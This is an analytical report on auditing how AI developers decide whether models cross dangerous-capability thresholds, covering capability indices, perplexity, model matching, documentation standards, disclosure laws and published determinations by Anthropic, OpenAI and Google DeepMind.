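Two models can be compared by training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. This is a single physical quantity, but many developers don't disclose it. In a mid-2026 table, Epoch AI had no figure for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, and it labelled its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If those estimates are right, xAI used 7.6 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 2.9 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight months after GPT-5, scored within 0.3 points of it with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute.

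Release dates are useful alongside a measure of capability but can't replace one. They are public and exact, and models released in the same month were subject to roughly the same laws, tests and versions of the safety frameworks, which makes the determinations about them easier to compare. But developers release models of very different ability at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on the same day, and they are almost nine points apart on the index.

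### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Developers and evaluators rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops separating models once they all do well on it. The researchers therefore estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale. They assume that model $m$ will achieve this score on benchmark $b$:

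$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The paper uses the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both sets of benchmarks.

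Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2 per index point, a 0.3-point gap between models would change the score by 1.5 percentage points, from 53.0% for a model at 155.6 to 54.5% for a model at 155.9.

The method treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is untrue but defend it as the simplest version worth trying. It works fairly well, since their estimates predict the length of task that models can complete, a separate measure by METR, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, replaced the index with a rival one from the company Artificial Analysis for the 55% of papers where this was possible, and two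 of its main results kept the same direction. An auditor of safety thresholds could also repeat the matching on a second index.

Google DeepMind, one of the companies an auditor would want to compare, funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product and publishes the code, so outsiders can check it for favouritism.

### How precise the index is

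In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.22, with a 90% interval from 153.70 to 159.65. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval is as wide as about five months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. By that conversion, a model at the top of the interval could handle tasks more than twice as long as a model at the bottom.

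Claude Opus 4.6 scores 154.98 in the same edition, with an interval from 153.30 to 156.55. The gap between the two models is 1.24 points, but it is uncertain too. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard errors are about 1.81 and 0.99 points, and the 90% interval for the gap is

$$1.24 \pm 1.645\sqrt{1.81^2 + 0.99^2} \approx 1.24 \pm 3.4 .$$

Opus 4.6 could be about two points ahead, or GPT-5.3 Codex could be more than four and a half points ahead. The calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, but it still shows why overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. An auditor could reasonably say that these two are within five points of each other, but the data can't establish that they are within two.

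Scores also change between editions because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. In the mid-2026 table, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both unchanged, scored 155.55 and 155.85, a gap of only 0.30, and both intervals were more than ten points wide. An auditor should therefore take both scores from the same edition and record which one.

Each model also has only one score on the index, however much reasoning the user allows. Opus 4.6 has the same score with no extended reasoning as with the maximum, although its performance on a dangerous-capability test can differ greatly between the two settings.

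### Perplexity as a common measure

The primary source for OpenAI's proposal is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that Pachocki published in November 2026. A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

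A lower log-perplexity $L$ means that the model predicts text better. Perplexity is $e^L$, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or 2.7 tokens, and GPT-4 had 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

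Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. He expects further abilities to appear at a perplexity score of around 0.68 to 0.70 and admits that he doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for his proposal, because a benchmark can only test for abilities that somebody thought of, while perplexity keeps falling as models improve. He has not yet proposed a figure or a date for the first limit, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

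Perplexity is hard to compare between models from different companies because it is measured per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of $-\ln p_i$ is 80 for both. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other splits it into 80, the models' log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. This difference comes only from how the text was split, but it is as large as the real difference between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's models of 2026.

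Developers can fix this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who suggested doing so when he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. Suleyman called that access a special case.

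A harder problem, which Pachocki conceded, is that perplexity captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, as Mowshowitz points out, but they are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. An auditor who matched models on perplexity alone would pair GPT-4, from March 2023, with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

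Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. If so, allowing a fixed difference in perplexity between paired models would become a looser standard every year. Perplexity is better suited to tracking successive models from one developer, but an auditor still needs a second measure to capture what happens after pretraining.

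### Why equally capable models can differ in danger

A general index averages many skills, but a safety threshold concerns one of them. Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with its index and found a median correlation of 0.90. The lowest was 0.46, so the index accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on that benchmark. These correlations come from models of widely varying ability, and the index can't explain any difference in benchmark scores between two models with the same index score.

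Some of the remaining differences correspond to which company made the model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest pattern in the scores after general capability separates models that are good at agentic tasks, which require many steps with little supervision, from models that are good at vision and maths. This pattern is only borderline significant, but if it is real, it matters for cybersecurity, because attacking a network is an agentic task that requires little vision.

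Specialised training can widen such gaps. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index but be very capable in its own field. Developers can also create a gap deliberately by filtering training data. If one developer removes detailed virology texts and another leaves them in, their models could score the same on coding and maths while only the second could help someone make a virus. Both developers could then be right if only the second declared its biology threshold crossed.

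The conditions of the test matter as much as the training. Better tools raise a model's score, so an auditor should compare results from tests that gave the models similar tools. The auditor also needs to know whether the safeguards were on, because a model could score low either because it refused to write an attack or because it didn't know how. If one model were tested with its safeguards off and another as released to the public, the second would look less capable than it is.

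Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on dangerous material, so an attacker may be able to make it more capable of harm than it was at release. Where possible, an auditor should compare open-weight models with each other. When comparing one with a closed model, the auditor should include an attempt at such retraining in the open-weight model's test.

### Matching step by step

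An auditor starts by choosing the variables used to match models. For a first comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, the auditor might use the general index and the release date, and compare only each company's main models, leaving out the cheaper versions and the expensive "Pro" ones. The auditor writes these choices down before looking at any determination.

The auditor next sets a maximum distance between paired models. It should be small enough that the remaining difference wouldn't plausibly justify a different determination, but if it is much smaller than the measurement error, luck will largely determine which models are paired. A reasonable starting limit is two index points, which is equivalent to less than two months of progress at the frontier. The auditor might also require that the models were released within three weeks of each other.

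The auditor then pairs each model with the closest eligible model from the other company, using each model only once. Four pairs released between November 2025 and July 2026 meet the date rule. The scores come from Epoch AI's later edition.

| Anthropic model | OpenAI model | Days apart | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's score | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | 11 | 149.97 | 149.63 | −0.34 |
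| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 | 154.98 | 156.22 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 155.93 | 158.67 | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 161.59 | 161.06 | −0.53 |

The two-point limit excludes the Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 pair. The auditor then checks the remaining three pairs for balance, meaning whether one company's models are systematically more capable even though each pair is close. OpenAI's models lead by a negligible 0.12 points on average. If they had led by 1.5 points in every pair, all three pairs would still have been within the limit, but OpenAI would have had slightly more reason to declare a crossing each time.

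Finally, the auditor varies the maximum distance. A limit of three points brings back the fourth pair and raises OpenAI's average lead to 0.78 points. A limit of one point leaves two pairs. It excludes Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which would have passed in the earlier edition of the index, where they were 0.30 points apart. If the audit's conclusion depends on whether that pair is included, the auditor should say that it depends on a revision to the index.

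### Testing the February 2026 pair

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex are about as close a match as one can find using general measures. Anthropic and OpenAI released them on the same day, 5 February 2026, both as closed models that customers use through an online interface. Their scores are 0.30 or 1.24 points apart, depending on the edition. Neither model's training compute is public, so it can't be used to check the match.

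The match is weaker in coding. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, beat Opus 4.6 by 12 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment*. On the invented benchmark above, a 12-point difference near the middle of the range would correspond to about 2.4 index points, over the limit of two. Terminal-Bench doesn't test hacking, but hacking is also done largely through the command line.

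OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, while Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply to Opus 4.6. Even if both companies had used the same threshold, OpenAI's model might have crossed it first because it was better at the relevant work. To check whether it was better, an auditor would compare the two models on Epoch AI's separate cyber index, which includes many cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Both indexes use the same scale, so the auditor could keep the two-point limit.

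The general index and Terminal-Bench don't show whether the two models match in biology. To find out, an auditor would need both models' results on a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, run by one evaluator with the same tools and the same handling of refusals. The two models could be a good match for a biology threshold but a poor one for a cyber threshold.

### The trap in developers' own scores

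The scores developers publish for their own models are the easiest to find, but matching models on them is risky. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examined 22 model and system cards and found that developers often test different things. When two developers do report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions of it, different tools or different amounts of reasoning. The 12-point gap on Terminal-Bench could partly reflect such differences.

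Matching models on developers' own scores can bias an audit of thresholds as well as add noise, because a developer that tests weakly on ordinary benchmarks is likely to test weakly for dangerous capabilities too. Suppose two developers each declare a crossing when their own estimate reaches 65. Developer A's model has a true capability of 67, but A's weak elicitation understates it by five points, so A reports 62. Developer B tests well and reports 62 for a model whose true capability is 62. An auditor who matched on reported scores would pair these models, see that neither developer had declared a crossing and conclude that they were consistent, even though A's model is over the threshold. With scores from an independent evaluator, the auditor would instead have paired A's model with a model of B's at 67, which B would have declared over the threshold.

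To find out whether equally capable models get the same decision, an auditor needs scores from one evaluator that tested both with the same settings. Reported scores can still help show whether two developers reach the same decision when they believe they have the same evidence.

Epoch AI's index only partly meets that requirement. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it also takes scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may choose results that favor their models. Since the code is public, an auditor can refit the index without the developers' scores and check whether the same models still count as similar.

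## The records an audit needs and the records that exist

An auditor who has matched two models still needs to know how each developer reached its determination. That requires a record of each determination detailed enough for a second person to check it.

### The minimum record

An audit needs a record of exactly which version of the model the developer tested, because a company may test several versions during training and release a different one. The record also needs to include the threshold and the version of the framework, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks. It should list the indicators, their cut-offs and the date the developer set them, because a developer that has already seen the score can set the cut-off just above it.

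The auditor also needs the test's elicitation settings, including the tools, the token budget and whether the safeguards were on. The record has to include the number of attempts or human participants and a margin of error for the results. It also has to name the evaluator and the person or model that graded the answers, because developers increasingly use language models as graders. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warns such graders can overlook harmful information and favour models from their own company.

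The last items are the decision, the reasons and the date. The decision needs three possible values: "crossed", "not crossed" and "not ruled out". Without dates, OpenAI's August and September statements about Astra would seem to contradict each other.

The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.5 and the upper biology threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time. The test results come from Anterola and colleagues' account of what Anthropic has published. The last column lists what an auditor would have to look for in the system card or request from the company.

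| Item | Entry for Claude Opus 4.5 | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 | The version that the trial's participants used |
| Threshold and framework | Upper biology threshold, 2025 policy | The policy's version number |
| Indicator and cut-off | How much better people plan an attack with the model's help; a factor of 2, set in advance, as a warning sign | The result at which Anthropic would have declared a crossing |
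| Elicitation | Private trial | Tools, time allowed, state of the safeguards |
| Attempts | A small group of people | The number with and without the model |
| Result | A factor of 1.97, with no confidence interval | The interval or the individual scores |
| Evaluator | Anthropic | Who graded the plans |
| Decision | Not crossed | Whether Anthropic ruled the model out or merely failed to rule it in |
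| Reasons | The factor was just under the warning sign | The weight of this trial beside the other tests |
| Date | November 2025 | The dates of the decision and of the cut-off |

The missing confidence interval is the most serious gap. Suppose the participants scored 30 points on average without the model and 59 with it, and each average has a standard error of 5 points. These are invented figures that give the same factor of 1.97. The standard error of the factor is then about

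$$1.97\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{5}{30}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{5}{59}\right)^2}\approx 0.37 ,$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.7. The model could be well below the warning sign or well above it. With standard errors of half a point, the interval would be 1.90 to 2.04, and an auditor could at least say that the model was very close to the line.

### How well the public test results are documented

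Ordinary test results are the part of the record that outsiders can study in bulk. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026. They combined a shared database of test runs with descriptions of benchmarks and public catalogues of models. Sources often give one model several names, so the researchers' program first merges the names, then traces each score to a particular benchmark, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule.

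For each result, a reader can see whether the settings needed to rerun the test are included, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it can be compared with other scores. Reuel and colleagues chose these four checks after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing people who use test results in government, industry and research. Because a well-documented test can still be a bad one, they deliberately give no grades.

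The 101,955 results cover 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of these combinations, at least one setting needed for a rerun is missing, so only 1,763 are complete. An ordinary benchmark needs just two settings to count as complete: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens. A test in which the model works through many steps with tools also needs a plan and limits for the run, and no result of this type included them. Results on cyber ranges, which are tests of this type, depend heavily on the token budget, so scores reported without the limits can't show which of two models is more capable.

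The check behind the 96.5% is strict because one missing setting is enough to fail, even though some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature. But it is lenient in ignoring the hardware and the random seed, which can also affect a result.

Developers document their tests even less thoroughly than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an independent party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The independent parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

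Only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so an auditor usually has no second measurement to check a score against. Where there are two, they often disagree. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the program correctly identified only 77.4% of a sample of 200 benchmark names. If it mistakes one benchmark for two, two independent reports on the same benchmark will look like single reports on different ones.

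The developer is the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of multi-step work and 12.5% for general benchmarks. That low share offers limited reassurance for an audit of thresholds, because many safety tests measure whether a model refuses a harmful request, while a capability threshold concerns what the model could do if it didn't refuse. A company's private test of whether its model can help with biological weapons enters the database only if the company publishes a result and someone adds it.

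Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their database is incomplete and over-represents English-language benchmarks and leading models. They also deliberately exclude decisions made before or during a test, such as a commitment to a protocol, and judgements about whether a score is acceptable under a safety threshold. An auditor can use the database to check an indicator but won't find the cut-off or the determination in it.

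Scores for the completeness of model documentation have the same limitation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to judge the public documents for 50 models and found that leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic disclosed about 80% of what the scorecard covers. Developers lost the most points on safety items, including tests for deception. The scorecard includes points for information on biological and cyber risks but has no item for a threshold, a cut-off or a determination, so a developer could score 100% without publishing enough to reconstruct any of its decisions.

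### Standards for keeping better records

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the repository that supplies the test runs in Evaluation Cards. Each entry records who ran the test, how they obtained the result, which model they tested and through which service, the settings, the scoring rule, and any margin of error. Contributors can add the individual questions and answers. If a setting is unknown, its field stays empty so that nobody mistakes a default value for a recorded one. The repository keeps contradictory results side by side, and maintainers correct errors openly instead of overwriting entries.

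Every Eval Ever is the most widely adopted of these standards. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering, by its own count, 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It grew partly because programs automatically convert the output of three common testing tools, so contributors don't have to fill in forms. Because so little is required of contributors, many entries lack the settings an auditor needs.

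Two other standards are closer to what a threshold audit needs. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM (ChemBio) in 2025 for the chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. Under STREAM, a report should explain what threat a test represents, how the evaluator built and graded it, how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the model's ability, how the model and a human baseline performed, and how the results bear on the conclusion. An auditor would use these details to judge how meaningful a biology score is. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed Audit Cards the same year to record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluator's identity and conflicts of interest, the access the developer gave, and who reviewed the findings. An auditor would use this record to judge whether the evaluator was free to report an unfavorable result.

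Neither has a public store of completed records comparable to Every Eval Ever. Reuel and colleagues write that most reporting standards remain proposals, and they blame the work of filling in forms by hand. They offer an automated alternative, so they have an interest in that diagnosis. But automation can't recover a cut-off that a developer never wrote down. For an audit, the practical solution is to store test results in the Every Eval Ever format and attach a short decision record with the threshold, framework version, cut-offs, decision, reasons and dates.

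### Why the record of decisions is thinner

There are far fewer determinations than test results. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a public model, but only a developer with a capability threshold can record a determination under it. These developers release a few leading models a year. Matching Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models over nine months produced only four pairs, and the models in one pair were too far apart to use.

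The public may never see determinations about models that a company doesn't release. System cards usually accompany a release, so a company that cancels one has no routine reason to publish its tests. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model in September over safety concerns. More cases may follow. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article from early December, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

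Developers have a good reason to keep details of biology tests secret. An attacker could learn which steps to get help with from a detailed account of where a model helped novices and where it failed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding some safety information, and adds that other details, such as those on computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The security reason applies to test questions and model answers, but hardly to the number of participants, the margin of error or the cut-off, which a developer could publish without describing the task.

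Some thresholds have no cut-off to publish, such as the biology threshold in Anthropic's April 2026 policy. An auditor can then record the developer's argument and its date, and should mark the cut-off as "none set" rather than "not disclosed".

### How selective publication distorts a comparison

Missing determinations harm an audit more when a developer's decision about a model affects whether it publishes the determination. Suppose developers A and B each test ten models with true capabilities of 40, 44, 48, 52, 56, 58, 62, 66, 70 and 74. Both measure capability perfectly. A declares a crossing at 60 and publishes every determination. B is stricter and declares a crossing at 55, but it shelves every model that crosses and publishes determinations only for the models it releases.

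| Developer | Applied threshold | Models tested | Models over the threshold | Determinations published | Crossings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In the published record, A declares crossings for 40% of its models and B for none, so B looks more lenient, although it is stricter. Matching doesn't help, because the auditor can pair only the four models that B released, and A and B agree on all of them. They disagree about the models at 56 and 58, but B's determinations for those are missing because B decided they had crossed and didn't release them.

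The distortion can also run the other way if a developer announces crossings to advertise how capable its models are and says little about models that passed easily. OpenAI's August announcement about the unreleased Astra shows that companies don't always hide such results.

An auditor can limit the damage by finding out how many models each developer tested. If a developer tested $N$ models, published $k$ crossings and left $u$ determinations unpublished, its true rate of crossings lies between

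$$\frac{k}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+u}{N}.$$

For B this range is 0% to 60%. It includes A's 40%, so the auditor would know that the record can't show which developer declares crossings more often. An auditor who didn't know $N$ would have no reason to doubt the false comparison. A public list of every model a developer has tested against its thresholds, giving only the decision on each, would remove most of the problem at little risk to security.

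### What the law lets outsiders see

California's Senate Bill 53 already makes part of the record public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require the items in the minimum record, so a summary can comply without stating a cut-off or the number of attempts. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

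The law also covers some of what system cards miss. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which can include models they never release. The office doesn't have to share these summaries with the public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. Incident reports can reveal a determination that turned out badly, but an audit also needs records of determinations that led to no incident.

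Developers that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice give a report on each covered model to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The report contains their risk assessment and their reasons for accepting the risk. The AI Office is therefore better placed than the public to compare developers' reasoning. What it learns may remain unpublished, because the Code requires at most a published summary.

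The United States has no federal equivalent yet, though developers support several versions of one. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and that OpenAI backs it. Under a draft that Anthropic has circulated, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers periodically and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the department within 72 hours. These reports would alert officials to the clearest dangers, but a consistency audit depends on borderline models, which might never trigger one. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's, so its effect on public records depends on what it replaces them with.

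Other governments are at an earlier stage. Australia announced in November that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has published neither a draft law nor the thresholds for deciding which companies are covered. Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta have not signed it, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that nobody has settled how to enforce it.

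### What evaluators inside a company can see

Outside evaluators can see more than the law makes public if a developer gives them access. The terms of that access have usually been private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A developer can therefore withhold an outsider's findings as well as its own.

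Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and interview staff. Those records and interviews are likely to contain the reasons for a determination. An auditor who could only test the model could reproduce a score but couldn't learn why the company's leaders thought it was acceptable.

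Outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks from using a model inside the company during development. Apollo Research has a stake in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument applies to OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A test of the final version can't show whether the company recognised on time that the model had crossed that threshold.

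Anthropic went furthest towards such access in October. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. A cut-off or a test result doesn't obviously belong in any of those categories, but the reasons for a determination might be legally privileged if the company's lawyers had advised on it.

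METR may also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That would help an auditor tell missing evidence from withheld evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a lower tier of access, according to the same report. It conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The public record is weakest in biology, so restricting a specialist evaluator there does harm, even if it sometimes prevents the release of dangerous details.

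An embedded team can check whether a company follows its own framework. To check consistency between companies, it needs similar access to at least two of them and permission to compare what it finds. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators. If both companies chose the same organisation and allowed it to complete the minimum record for each model, it could publish a comparison of their decisions without revealing the tests.

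### The proposed standards body

A body that sets standards for several developers could require a common record. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

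李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest public list of planned functions for the AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. The organisation would accredit auditors, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. Its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would share testing with the Commerce Department's existing testing centre. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments. A common record would then cover the companies that already publish the most, and an auditor still couldn't compare them with developers whose models anyone can download and modify.

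Independence is another open question. The candidates for scientific adviser included the head of METR, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. If that person were appointed, METR could seek accreditation from a body its own head advises. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a standards body could adopt similar rules for its advisers.

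The companies may also need legal permission to coordinate. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on safety standards. Fladgate reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that are also lobbying for new regulation. He is concerned that the leading companies could use shared rules to keep competitors out. A common format for publishing determinations raises that concern less than a common limit on capability would, because each company would still choose its own threshold and would only have to show how it applied that threshold.

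## What developers decided about comparable models

Developers have published enough determinations since May 2025 for an auditor to compare some of them model by model. The table below groups them by domain. The ECI scores come from the mid-2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. If a model has a dash instead of a score, an auditor has to match it on other evidence. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one, and a test result that reaches the alert threshold prompts a closer look.

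"None" means the developer made no decision because it had no threshold to apply. "Open" means an auditor still has to fill in the entry from the developer's own report, and it isn't evidence that the developer failed to decide.

| Domain | Model | Date | ECI | Decision | Stated ground | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | Treated as over the lower threshold | Anthropic couldn't rule it out | Yes |
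| Biology | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | – | Treated as High | OpenAI had no definitive proof but chose caution | Yes |
| Biology | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | – | Undecided, later "not reached" | Enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold | Yes, at first |
| Biology | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Treated as High | As for ChatGPT agent | Yes |
| Biology | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | Not reached | Answers lacked novelty and detail | No |
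| Biology | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | Upper threshold not crossed | Uplift just under the warning sign | No |
| Biology | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 | Upper threshold not crossed | A literal reading missed the intended risk | No |
| Biology | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | – | Not reached | Modest average results, and experts had to steer the model | No |
| Cyber | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | Not reached | Completed none of 13 simulated attacks | No |
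| Cyber | GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | Treated as High | OpenAI couldn't rule it out | Yes |
| Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | None | No threshold | – |
| Cyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | Not reached | Reached only the alert threshold | No |
| Cyber | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | None | No threshold | – |
| Cyber | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | Treated as High | Open | Open |
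| Cyber | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | – | Not reached | Reached only the alert threshold | No |
| Cyber | Astra | September 2026 | – | Critical | Further tests confirmed it | In August only |
| AI R&D | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | Not reached | Score on research tasks well below the alert threshold | No |
| AI R&D | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | – | Not reached | Couldn't chain tasks into research without people | No |
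| AI R&D | OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models | 2026 | – | Open | Open | Open |
| Several | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – | Some thresholds not ruled out | Open | Yes, for those |
| All | Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 154.6 | Open | Open | Open |
| All | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | April 2026 | – | Open | Open | Open |

Meta's and xAI's models matter to an audit because some of them have close matches from other developers. Meta released Muse Spark eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and the two are 1.7 index points apart. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the other companies' tests. But xAI's limit on answering restricted requests applies with the safeguards on, so a finding that a Grok model stays within it would not be equivalent to Google DeepMind's "not reached". Timing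 also differs, since xAI last updated its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after it released the model.

### Biology: from shared doubt to different answers

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated models as having crossed a biological risk threshold without definitive proof that they had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with the safeguards required by its lower threshold because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in July and GPT-5 as High in August, though it had no definitive proof that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

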